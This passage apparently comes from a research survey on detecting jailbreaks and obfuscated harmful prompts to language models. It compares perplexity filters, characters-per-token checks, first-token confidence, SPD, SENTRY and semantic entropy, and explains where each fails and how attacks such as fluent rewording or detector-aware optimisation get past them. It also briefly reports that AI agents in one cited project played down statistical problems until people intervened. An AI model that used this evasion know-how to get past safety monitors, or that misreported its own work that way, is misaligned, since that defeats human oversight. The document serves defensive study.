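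Rubenbauer and colleagues expected aligned models to be confident when refusing harmful requests and hesitant when answering them, because safety training reinforces refusals and the models have seen little text that resembles harmful answers. Their scores only partly support this. Llama 2 7B and Falcon3 were much more certain when refusing plain harmful requests than when answering harmless ones. Llama 3.2 3B also refused every plain harmful request, but its score was 0.19, slightly above the 0.15 it had for harmless requests.

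Without any attack, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 13B and a version of Llama 8B trained on output from DeepSeek R1 answered between 62% and 94% of harmful requests, according to a keyword search. Their uncertainty scores were only 0.02 to 0.04 higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Under attack, Mistral's score rose from 0.14 to 0.59 and the DeepSeek-trained model's from 0.16 to 0.81, while Vicuna's fell from 0.23 to 0.16. In the two models whose scores rose, the form of the prompt seems to have affected uncertainty more than the harmful content did.

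This evidence is limited because the scores cover only ten tokens and, according to the researchers, a keyword search works poorly for Mistral and Vicuna. The DeepSeek-trained model writes out its reasoning before answering, so its first ten tokens may not reveal whether it will comply. A model could also begin a harmful answer confidently and become less certain once it reaches the details.

Further training may lower entropy on harmless questions too. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 factual questions. For at least 40% of the questions, all ten answers meant the same thing, and a looser method of grouping answers raised the figure to 79%. Semantic entropy is zero in such cases whether the answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC for finding errors was 0.50, no better than chance. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.60.

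Liu traced much of this uniformity to training. Qwen3-14B gave ten equivalent answers to 28.5% of questions after instruction training, up from 1.0% before. In another series of models, the largest increase came from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The effect varied widely, and one model trained with a different recipe gave uniform answers to only 0.5% of questions.

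If obfuscation takes a prompt outside the range of this training, the answers might become more varied again. That would be a genuine increase in uncertainty, but it would affect harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Liu did not test obfuscated prompts, so this is only a possibility.

An attack can also leave a model's answers uniform. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents tried to detect jailbreaks with semantic entropy. The method performed poorly, so the agents switched to investigating why. They hypothesized that in more than 80% of the missed attacks, the model had given nearly the same response each time. The project plan had also included the risk of the opposite error, in which complex but harmless prompts produce high entropy.

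## Can the text of the prompt give obfuscation away?

A service has to sample several answers before it can calculate predictive or semantic entropy. Checking the prompt's text takes less computation and lets the service block a request before the model generates anything. Simple checks detect encoded and garbled text very well, but they mostly miss fluent rewording and also flag harmless text that is unusual.

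### Perplexity filters

In 2023, researchers showed that a program could build jailbreaks by adding a suffix of gibberish tokens to a plainly worded harmful request. These suffixes look much like text with surface distortion, and most of the evidence on perplexity filters comes from trying to catch them. Adding a suffix isn't quite obfuscation, though, because the request itself doesn't change.

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2, a small, older model, to calculate each prompt's perplexity, and flagged any prompt above a threshold. Nearly 90% of the machine-made attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, while ordinary English prose generally scored much lower.

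Some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many were very short, or contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), one extra letter raises GPT-2's perplexity from 137 for "This film is good" to 1,045 for "This film is goodd". People who write in a dialect or a second language may set off false alarms in the same way.

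Prompt length helps to separate attacks from harmless prompts with extreme perplexities. The attacks were long because each suffix followed a complete request, whereas the harmless prompts were often only a few words. Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on perplexity and length together, and it caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks. Its overall score implies that it wrongly flagged about one of roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts. But it missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test, which had perplexities like those of ordinary text.

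Averaging over a whole prompt can also hide a short stretch of gibberish. Suppose a question about bread has 30 ordinary tokens with a surprisal of 3 nats each and ten garbled ones with a surprisal of 9. The average is 4.5, which gives a perplexity of 90, but the garbled stretch on its own has a perplexity of about 8,100. A windowed filter therefore divides the prompt into windows $W_j$ of $w$ tokens and uses the highest perplexity among them:

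$$\text{score}(x) = \max_j\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i \in W_j} s(x_i)\right).$$

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both kinds of filter on five models, with windows of ten tokens. They set each threshold at the highest value found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so that the filters would pass those requests and flag only the suffixes. Both filters caught almost every attack, but the whole-prompt filter also flagged 6.3% of harmless instructions on average, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. With Vicuna as the scoring model, these rates were 11% and 15%. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop so many ordinary queries, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

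### Attacks that read normally

Jain and colleagues also tried to generate suffixes with low perplexity. With the programs available in 2023, the suffixes that got past the filter usually stopped working as jailbreaks. Newer programs can produce readable suffixes that still work, and *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a de facto requirement for attacks.

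*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) compared 1,012 suffix attacks with 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have a similar range of perplexities. The matching was meant to make whole-prompt perplexity useless for telling the two groups apart, and it did, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51 across six models. The best windowed filter for each model still reached 0.77 to 0.91, so many attacks contained an unusual stretch even though they looked normal overall.

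Their own detector adds up small deviations that a window might miss. As the model reads the prompt, the detector records the token entropy $H_t$ at each position. It compares this with the median $m$ and spread $\sigma$ of the entropies in the system prompt, the fixed instructions that come before every user's message, and keeps a running sum that can't fall below zero:

$$z_t = \frac{H_t - m}{\sigma}, \qquad W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + z_t).$$

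If four tokens have deviations of −0.5, 1, 1 and 1, the running sum is 0, 1, 2 and then 3. A detector with a threshold of 2.5 raises an alarm at the fourth token, although no single token was extreme. This method had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91, and it matched or beat the best windowed filter on five of the six models. On Llama 2 7B, a running sum of surprisal did better than one of entropy (0.92 against 0.88), which suggests that most of the benefit comes from adding up the deviations.

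Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested only suffixes added after an ordinary request, so the text changes character partway through. A request reworded from start to finish has no such change, though it might still differ enough from the system prompt to be flagged.

Perplexity filters do worst when the whole prompt is fluent. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested a windowed perplexity filter at five thresholds, using 100 jailbreak prompts and six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The prompts came from more than 40 public sources and included role-play, hypothetical scenarios and paraphrases. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 combinations of prompt, model and threshold, and 346 successful jailbreaks passed. The combinations aren't independent, since they reuse the same 100 prompts.

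The study also shows that chance can make a filter look useful. Attacks on the model Phi-4 succeeded 24% of the time without a defence and 11% with the perplexity filter. The filter had blocked nothing, so the drop must come from variation between runs or in the scoring.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar pattern for malicious instructions hidden in emails. A perplexity threshold worked extremely well against unreadable strings but poorly against readable attacks.

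### Attacks that look more normal than harmless text

Perplexity can also be misleadingly low when text repeats, because repeated text is easy for a model to predict. Suppose a song has four identical choruses, and the tokens have an average surprisal of 4 nats in the first chorus and 0.2 in each of the other three. The average across all four is 1.15 nats, which gives a perplexity of 3.2, compared with 55 for the first chorus alone. Alon and Kamfonas saw the same effect in prompts that ended with a row of exclamation marks. These prompts all had a perplexity below 18.

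Long jailbreak prompts often repeat their instructions, which lowers their perplexity. A harmless one-line question can have a higher perplexity because it gives the model little context for predicting the next word. A long prompt can also hide the effect of an encoded passage on perplexity. If 20 encoded tokens with a surprisal of 7 nats each are mixed with 400 ordinary tokens with a surprisal of 2, the prompt's perplexity is only 9.4. In one experiment on encoded attacks, detection by perplexity did far worse than chance.

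Studies of malicious documents that attackers plant for a model to retrieve have found the same reversal. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), documents containing repeated text had lower perplexity than clean ones. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), planted passages had an average perplexity of 11.4, compared with 20.1 for genuine financial texts, so flagging high perplexity gave an AUROC of only 0.20. Flagging low perplexity instead would catch these passages, but it would also flag clear, conventional writing.

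### Characters per token

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposed a check that uses only the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens before the model reads it. The check doesn't need a model's probabilities.

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. Their developers start with single bytes, which in English text correspond to single characters. A program finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text and merges it into a new token, then repeats the process many thousands of times. Common strings, such as "bread", end up as single tokens. Encoded or distorted strings are too rare to have earned tokens of their own, so the tokenizer has to build them from short pieces. The check measures this with a simple ratio:

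$$\text{CPT} = \frac{\text{number of characters}}{\text{number of tokens}}.$$

"How do I bake bread?" has 20 characters, including spaces. A tokenizer might split it into six tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark, for a ratio of 3.3 characters per token. "H0w d0 1 b4k3 br34d?" also has 20 characters, but if it splits into 14 tokens, the ratio is 1.4. For GPT-4o's tokenizer, Zychlinski and Kainan flag text with a ratio below 2.92. In their example, 613 characters from a famous speech became 128 tokens in plain English and 294 in a simple cipher, so the ratio fell from 4.8 to 2.1.

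They tested the method on about 20,000 English prompts from seven public collections and five altered versions of each: reversed text, digits for letters, a cipher and two computer encodings. The best thresholds for four tokenizers lay between 2.69 and 2.92. At those thresholds, the method correctly distinguished plain prompts from any one altered form 99.1% to 99.8% of the time. It worked on texts as short as about three tokens.

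Zychlinski and Kainan don't give a false-positive rate, but their results allow an estimate. For each tokenizer, accuracy was identical on four of the five altered forms, as one would expect if nearly all the errors came from wrongly flagging the same plain prompts. Each comparison used equal numbers of plain and altered prompts, so an accuracy of 99.6% would mean a false-positive rate of about 0.8%. By this reasoning, the rate ranged from 0.4% for Llama 3.2's tokenizer to 1.2% for Gemma 3's. The paper doesn't mention testing the thresholds on separate data, so the rates could be higher on new prompts, especially ones with a lot of code.

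If an attacker encodes only part of a prompt, the ordinary text raises the average, so the check slides a five-token window along the text and calculates the ratio inside each window. Zychlinski and Kainan illustrate this with one example and report no error rates. More windows mean more chances of a false alarm. A 500-token prompt contains 496 windows, and if each had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 39% of such prompts would be flagged. Overlapping windows aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a web address or a product code could still cause a false alarm.

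The same paper compares the ratio with perplexity, using three small models with 270 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In the plots, the perplexities of plain and altered prompts overlapped, and adding characters per token separated them clearly. The paper reports no error rates for perplexity, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The overlap may arise partly because some encodings use very few symbols. If a text consists only of zeros and ones in random order, and each digit is one token, a model that has picked up the pattern has only two options at each step. The perplexity is then about 2, which is lower than for most English prose, while the number of characters per token is only 1.

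Languages such as Chinese and Arabic are harder to handle because ordinary text in them also has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan add a second check with GPT-2's tokenizer, which was built mainly for English. It often splits a single Chinese character into several tokens, and converting each token back to text separately produces more characters than the original had. This doesn't happen with encoded English, so the second check can distinguish it from ordinary text in these languages. But they did not test encoded Chinese or Arabic, and a service that exempted those scripts would have no protection against it. They also did not test look-alike letters, which usually come from other alphabets and so might pass as foreign text.

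### Tone and relevance

Another approach is to judge how a message is written. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) studies a program in which medical students practise by interviewing a simulated patient. The paper uses "jailbreak" more loosely than usual, for messages that steer the conversation into unprofessional, unsafe or irrelevant territory, most of which wouldn't count as harmful requests elsewhere.

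The data consisted of 2,302 messages from 158 conversations. Two people labelled each message as a jailbreak or not, and six rated it for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction from the task. Nguyen and colleagues trained small language models to predict the four ratings, then trained seven simple classifiers to label messages from those predictions alone. They set aside 11 whole conversations for testing.

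The most accurate classifier caught 50 of the 61 jailbreaks in the test and wrongly flagged 17 of the 220 other messages, a false-positive rate of 7.7%. The same type of classifier caught 55 and wrongly flagged 14 when it used human ratings instead of predicted ones, so errors in the predicted ratings explain some of the mistakes. The first classifier's reported AUROC of 0.87 equals the average of its accuracy on jailbreaks and its accuracy on harmless messages. It therefore seems to have been calculated from yes-or-no decisions rather than scores, and isn't comparable with the other AUROCs above.

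The classifiers often missed messages with an appropriate tone, such as polite requests for the answer to the exercise and "Listen to his forehead", which is medical nonsense phrased as a normal instruction. False alarms included an unfinished sentence and the remark "Good for you."

These features work because a consultation has a narrow purpose, so a message that doesn't belong stands out. A general chatbot gets questions on every topic and in every tone, so it has no such norm to compare them with. Fluent rewording also tends to leave a request polite and coherent, like the messages these classifiers missed.

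### Which kinds of obfuscation are visible

Encodings, ciphers and digits substituted for letters are easy to detect because they break words into fragments. Look-alike and invisible characters need a different check, but a program can search for them directly.

These methods mostly fail to detect fluent rewording. Rare synonyms and contorted grammar may raise perplexity somewhat, but so does ordinary variation. In the example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, changing "This film is good" to "This film is bad" raised perplexity from 137 to 237. A threshold low enough to flag an ornate request would also flag many plain ones.

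The forms of obfuscation that are easiest to detect were also the least dangerous in Maddula's tests of small models, so checking for them matters mainly for larger models that can decode them. Verse often worked in the tests by Bisconti and colleagues, but it uses ordinary words and spelling, so counting characters per token is unlikely to catch it.

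## Do the first words of the answer reveal an attack?

Checks on the prompt's text mostly miss fluent rewording, but the beginning of the answer might still reveal the attack. If an attack pushes a model towards both refusing and complying, the uncertainty should appear in the first few tokens, and a service could stop the answer before the user sees any of it. Several detectors built on this idea work well on Llama 2. On some other models, however, an attack makes the opening of the answer more certain, so a simple threshold that flags high uncertainty would tend to flag ordinary prompts instead of attacks.

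### Fifty probabilities at five positions

Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed a detector called SPD in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*. They had noticed that after a harmless prompt, one or two tokens usually had nearly all the probability of starting the answer, while after an attack, more tokens had a substantial chance of starting it.

SPD records this pattern as a table of numbers. At each of the first five positions in the answer, it takes the 50 likeliest tokens and calculates their surprisals. If $p_{i,k}$ is the probability of the $k$-th likeliest token at position $i$, the entries are

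$$h_{i,k} = -\ln p_{i,k}, \qquad i = 1,\dots,5, \quad k = 1,\dots,50.$$

Suppose the two most likely openings for an answer about bread have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01, which give surprisals of 0.02 and 4.61. If the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.30 instead, the first surprisal rises to 0.69 and the second falls to 1.20.

The 250 numbers then go to a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns a boundary between two groups from labelled examples. It compares the new prompt's table $H$ with the tables $H_j$ of the training prompts:

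$$f(H) = b + \sum_j \alpha_j\, y_j\, e^{-\gamma \lVert H - H_j \rVert^2}.$$

Here $y_j$ is 1 for an attack and −1 for a harmless prompt. Training sets the weights $\alpha_j$ and the constant $b$, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly a training example's influence falls with distance. SPD flags the prompt if $f(H)$ is positive. This can work even if attacks don't have higher uncertainty than harmless prompts, as long as they look different from harmless prompts and resemble the attacks in the training data.

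The tests used four kinds of attack: gibberish suffixes, readable text that a program called AutoDAN evolves and puts before the request, rewriting by a second language model, and persuasive arguments. The last two are closest to fluent rewording. Candogan and colleagues kept only attacks that Llama Guard classified as successful, and trained a separate classifier for each model.

On Llama 2 7B, SPD caught 1,098 of 1,100 attacks and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 harmless prompts. A perplexity filter caught nearly all the suffixes but none of the AutoDAN prompts. The Llama 2 test included no rewritten or persuasive requests, because too few of them worked on that model. On Vicuna 13B, SPD caught 99% of the suffixes, 96% of the AutoDAN prompts, 79% of the rewritten requests and 21 of the 25 persuasive ones, but it also flagged 11.8% of the harmless prompts.

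OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely tokens at each position, so the researchers used five tokens at each of 25 positions for OpenAI's models. SPD then caught 85% to 91% of attacks on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, and flagged 10% to 13% of harmless prompts. The GPT-4 test contained only 40 attacks.

These results depend on having seen similar attacks before. The table shows the share of attacks on Vicuna that SPD caught after training on only one or two kinds:

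| Attacks in the training data | Gibberish suffixes | AutoDAN | Rewriting by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish suffixes | 98.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| AutoDAN | 0.0% | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Rewriting by a model | 34.0% | 13.3% | 82.7% |
| Suffixes and rewriting | 99.0% | 2.3% | 70.7% |

Each kind of attack seems to leave its own pattern in the probabilities. If they all caused the same kind of hesitation, a classifier trained on one should catch at least some of the others. Training on rewritten requests did carry over to persuasive ones, and SPD then caught 84% of them. Candogan and colleagues conclude that the training data must include the right family of attack, though not the exact method. They point out that retraining takes only seconds, but this helps only after somebody has noticed a new family.

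SPD also wrongly flagged harmless prompts of a kind missing from its training data. For Vicuna, it flagged 67.6% of programming tasks, but adding 200 such tasks to the training data cut this to 8.6%. For Llama 2, the rate was only 0.2% even without the extra examples.

The main results may also be somewhat too high. The full collection contained 2,042 suffix attacks but only 551 different suffixes, and 1,528 AutoDAN attacks but only 619 different prefixes. The researchers split the prompts at random, so the same suffix could appear in both training and test data with different requests attached.

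### One probability and an added instruction

*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents FJD, a method that flags a prompt when a single number, the model's confidence in the first token of its answer, is low. FJD puts a short encouraging instruction, such as "You are a good assistant", before every prompt and changes the temperature used to calculate the confidence.

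A model first gives each token $t$ a raw score $z_t$, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. With temperature $T$, first-token confidence becomes

$$C_{1,T}(x) = \max_t \frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}.$$

Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect with two prompts and a vocabulary of three tokens:

| Logits | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
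| 10, 8, 8 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

At temperature 1, the prompt in the second row has the higher confidence. At temperature 2, the order is reversed. A higher temperature gives less likely tokens more of the probability, and the second prompt has two competing tokens that matter, while the first has only one. This reversal can't happen with a guard model that has only two labels. The researchers say that attacks tend to spread the remaining probability more evenly over other tokens, so a higher temperature should lower confidence more for attacks than for other prompts. The new temperature affects only the score, not the answer.

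They tested six open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, comparing attacks with equal numbers of ordinary harmless prompts and choosing the temperature on training data. The table gives AUROC for AutoDAN and for a cipher attack, which uses a fixed format with examples of coded conversation. "Confidence" means first-token confidence with temperature scaling but without the added instruction:

| Model | AutoDAN: confidence | AutoDAN: FJD | Cipher: confidence | Cipher: FJD |
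|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.89 |

The added instruction accounts for most of the improvement. For AutoDAN on Vicuna 7B, plain first-token confidence had an AUROC of 0.16. Temperature scaling alone raised it to 0.17, the instruction alone to 0.79, and the two together to 0.80.

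Chen and colleagues attribute this to attention. They argue that the model can attend to the encouraging instruction when the prompt is harmless, which makes it more confident, but attends mostly to the attack when there is one. In their analysis of Vicuna 7B, the instruction contributed more to the first token after harmless prompts than after attacks, which supports this explanation. But if a few harmless words can turn a badly misleading signal into a fairly good one, first-token confidence depends heavily on how the prompt is set up, and a service that already uses a long system prompt might get different results.

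The choice of instruction mattered less on Llama 2 7B. Four alternative instructions gave AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96 against AutoDAN, compared with 0.89 without an instruction. Against the cipher attack, three of the four did slightly worse than no instruction.

The researchers also replaced the written instruction with a learned list of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the model spreads probability almost evenly over the vocabulary for attacks and puts almost all of it on one token for harmless prompts. On Vicuna 7B, AUROC rose to 0.997 for AutoDAN, which was in the training data, and to 0.93 for the cipher attack, which was not. This version trains the model to express a classification through its confidence, much as SPD trains a separate classifier, so it no longer measures uncertainty that was already there.

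### Ten tokens weighted by importance

SENTRY, the detector that Rubenbauer and colleagues built, uses the ten-token score mentioned earlier. The score is called TokenSAR, and other researchers had developed it to find factual errors. For each token $x_i$ in a sentence $s$, a program removes the token and measures how similar the shortened sentence is to the original. With $g$ for similarity, the importance of the token is

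$$R_i = 1 - \lvert g(s,\, s \setminus x_i)\rvert.$$

The program divides each importance by the total for the answer, so that the weights add up to 1, and then takes a weighted average of surprisal:

$$\text{TokenSAR} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{R_i}{\sum_j R_j}\,\bigl(-\ln p(x_i \mid \text{prompt}, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\bigr).$$

For example, the three-token answer "Preheat the oven" might have weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 and surprisals of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. Its TokenSAR score is 0.37, which is higher than the plain average surprisal of 0.27 because the most important token, "Preheat", is also the most surprising.

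Rubenbauer and colleagues call this score predictive entropy, but they calculate it from one answer instead of many samples. The model always picks the most likely token, so each surprisal is the negative logarithm of the highest probability at that position. SENTRY is therefore close to first-token confidence extended to ten tokens. Llama 2's typical score under attack is 0.42, which means the chosen tokens had a weighted geometric mean probability of 66%. Its score for harmless prompts is 0.14, which corresponds to 87%.

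The table gives the average score for the middle half of 50 prompts of each kind, and the share of attacks whose answers contained no refusal phrase:

| Model | Harmless | Plain harmful | Under attack | Attacks not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 94% |
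| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 100% |
| Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek R1 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 96% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% |

In the last column, a confused answer would also count as a success. But when the researchers read Llama 3 8B's answers in a preliminary test, they judged 47 of 50 attacks successful, so failure to understand the requests can't explain most of that model's results.

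SENTRY flags any prompt that scores above three-quarters of the harmless prompts, which means that it flags about a quarter of harmless prompts by design. The researchers compared its F1 with that of Llama Guard 3 1B and of length-normalised predictive entropy, which leaves out the importance weights:

| Model | SENTRY | Llama Guard 3 1B | Length-normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
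| Llama 3 8B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

The comparison puts Llama Guard at a disadvantage because it is built to detect harmful content and was given only the first ten tokens of each answer. In that space, an answer to a question about bread might only reach "Baking bread at home is easier than most people". A service would normally give a guard model the prompt or more of the answer. The importance weights made no difference on Llama 2, helped on five models and hurt on Vicuna.

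In a larger test with 200 prompts of each kind, SENTRY's F1 score for attacks was 0.77 to 0.82 on the four Llama models, while Llama Guard's was 0.05 to 0.54. SENTRY's lowest score was 0.35, on Falcon3.

### Attacks that make a model more certain

If Chen and colleagues had flagged high first-token confidence instead of low, the AUROC for AutoDAN would have been 0.95 on Vicuna 13B but 0.11 on Llama 2.

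The direction also depends on the attack, so even a rule chosen separately for each model would catch one attack and miss another. On Vicuna 7B, confidence was misleading for AutoDAN (AUROC 0.17) and useful for the cipher attack (0.80). On Vicuna 13B, the AUROC was 0.05 for AutoDAN, 0.30 for the cipher attack, and 0.55 and 0.66 for two groups of handwritten attacks.

The way programs build these attacks may explain part of this. Many of them search for text that makes the model open its answer with a particular agreeable phrase. If $p_1$ is the probability of the phrase's first token, the program tries to make the loss $L = -\ln p_1$ as small as possible. Candogan and colleagues work out how this loss depends on the logits:

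$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = \begin{cases} p_1 - 1 & \text{for the wanted token,}\\ p_t & \text{for any other token.}\end{cases}$$

The derivative of the loss is negative for the wanted token's logit and positive for all the others, so reducing the loss means raising that logit and lowering the rest. The paper offers this as intuition for why the logits shift, not as a proof.

It also suggests why an attack can either raise or lower confidence. Once the token the attacker wants is the most likely one, its probability $p_1$ is the first-token confidence, and a more thorough attack raises it. If a program stops searching as soon as a well-defended model complies, the agreeable opening may be only slightly more likely than a refusal, which leaves confidence low. On a model that is easy to attack, the same search could make the opening almost certain. This would fit the opposite results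 on Llama 2 and Vicuna, though it remains a conjecture. It also fits the simple model of refusal described earlier, in which uncertainty peaks when an attack works about half the time.

SENTRY's results show a similar reversal on Vicuna, where attacks scored 0.16 and harmless prompts 0.19. Vicuna refused only 4% of these attacks, so SENTRY was missing attacks that worked. Its F1 of 0.45 was lower than the 0.48 it would have got by flagging all 150 prompts, even if only the successful attacks counted as positives.

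Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weak safety training, since a model that has hardly learned to refuse is unlikely to be uncertain about whether to answer. Weak safety training can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral and the DeepSeek-trained model also answered most plain harmful requests, yet attacks raised their scores sharply.

Falcon3 also scored lower under attack than on harmless prompts, but it refused every attack. Missing those attacks does no harm, so SENTRY's poor F1 on Falcon3 is weak evidence of how well it would detect an attack that worked on that model.

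In the FJD study, prompt perplexity did far worse than chance at detecting encoded attacks. Against the cipher attack, its AUROC was between 0.007 and 0.027 on all six models. Flagging low perplexity instead of high would have separated attacks from other prompts almost perfectly, but only because every attack shared a fixed format and examples.

The direction can also differ between models when researchers measure entropy inside them. In *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), entropy trended downward on harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen3 but upward in Gemma. The researchers calculated AUROC in whichever direction suited each model. The resulting AUROC shows how much information the signal contains, but a service can use the signal only if its operator already knows the direction.

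Someone who knows how a detector works could also design attacks to mislead it. Chen and colleagues built attacks on Vicuna 7B that took FJD into account, and its AUROC dropped to 0.48. When they built the attacks on other models and transferred them to Vicuna, the AUROC stayed at about 0.9. Candogan and colleagues attacked Llama 2 with a program that penalized answers whose probabilities differed from those of harmless prompts. It found no working attack in 500 steps, whereas ordinary attacks usually succeeded within 300. They tested only one model and one kind of program, so a different search might still succeed.

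### Detecting the wrapper

A high score under attack doesn't show that the model was uncertain about harm. SENTRY's tests placed each attack request inside a wrapper, a fixed block of instructions, using one wrapper for Llama 2 and another for all the other models. Both wrappers told the model how to write its answer, as well as distorting the text and assigning a role. The harmless requests had no wrapper.

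Those instructions could raise surprisal on their own. The wrapper used for most models forbade apologies and several common words. A model asked for a bread recipe under the same restrictions would also have to avoid its usual phrases, so its first ten tokens might be less predictable. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to test harmless requests in the same wrapper, as in the four-group comparison proposed earlier.

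The DeepSeek-trained model's attack scores are a hint that the wrapper mattered. Their lower and upper quartiles were both 0.81, so at least half of the 50 attacks had nearly the same score. The model probably opened its answers with the same words whatever the request was, in which case SENTRY was detecting that stock opening.

Harmful requests without a wrapper scored only slightly above harmless ones on this model, which may have lowered SENTRY's F1 here. At least three-quarters of the attacks on this model scored far above the threshold of 0.16, but SENTRY's reported recall was only 68%. The most likely explanation is that Rubenbauer and colleagues also counted as positives the plain harmful requests that the model answered, and that SENTRY missed many of them. If they did count this way, flagging all 150 prompts would have given an F1 of 0.79, slightly better than SENTRY's 0.75.

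All of SPD's attacks had succeeded, and its harmless prompts were ordinary questions that a model would normally answer. The classifier was mostly comparing answers with other answers, so a difference between stock refusals and full answers can't account for its results. But training only on successful attacks doesn't separate the effect of harmful content from that of the attack's form, because every harmful request in the data has an attack attached and no harmless one does. The poor results on unfamiliar attacks suggest that the classifier relies heavily on the form.

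Candogan and colleagues ran one partial control. They asked Vicuna to begin its answers to harmless questions with the same agreeable phrase that many attacks try to force, and it did so 96.5% of the time. SPD's false positives fell from 11.8% to 0.5%, whereas they should have risen if SPD had simply learned to recognise that opening. The instruction made the opening more predictable, which moved the harmless prompts further from the attacks.

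This makes it unlikely that SPD reacts only to a forced phrase, but it doesn't show how SPD responds to the rest of an attack. A fuller control would add gibberish suffixes or AutoDAN's text to questions about bread. Unusual programming tasks, which are harmless and have no wrapper, caused most of SPD's alarms on Vicuna when the training data contained no such tasks.

*TERM* (2026) describes a related difficulty with attention entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention over earlier text as it generates an answer. The raw changes during an answer can be small, and the signal also fluctuates for harmless prompts. According to the paper, a nonzero signal is therefore not in itself a sign of harm.

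### Semantic entropy as a detector

Semantic entropy should avoid some of these problems because it ignores differences in wording. Suppose a service samples five answers to a suspicious prompt. If two refuse, two comply and one is vague, the semantic entropy is 1.05 nats, and the service could raise an alarm. The entropy is zero if all five refuse, but it is also zero if all five comply in the same way, which is the most dangerous outcome.

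The AI agents in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* tested this idea on Llama and Qwen models with two standard collections of harmful requests. Their detector missed 85% to 98% of the harmful prompts, and the agents attributed 73% to 97% of these misses to the models giving nearly the same refusal every time. Simpler measures of how much the answers varied did better. The results changed sharply with the settings.

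Failing to flag a prompt does no harm if the model refuses it, so these figures exaggerate the practical danger. But they show that semantic entropy can't replace a check for refusals. A system that combined the two could let consistent refusals through and examine the remaining answers, but it would still have trouble detecting an attack that works every time.

The evidence is weaker than the size of the failure suggests. AI systems did nearly all the design, programming and writing, and they played down statistical problems in early drafts until people intervened. Kuhn and colleagues had grouped answers by testing whether each followed from the other, but the agents used a numerical measure of similarity. An AI reviewer for a conference that required AI systems as first authors criticised this difference, though the code passed the organisers' audit. The standard version of semantic entropy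 might do better, but it would also assign zero to consistent refusals.

Sampling several answers is also slow. In *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) borrow the idea of semantic entropy without sampling answers. They train small classifiers on the model's activations to estimate the likelihood of a jailbreak before the model generates its first token.

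## Do the model's inner layers carry a better signal?

A language model produces its output probabilities only after dozens of layers have processed the prompt. Researchers with access to the earlier layers can calculate entropy there or train a classifier on the activations. Both methods separate typical harmful requests from typical harmless ones very well. But they do badly when the harmless requests resemble the harmful ones, which suggests that they depend largely on the form of a prompt.

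### The logit lens

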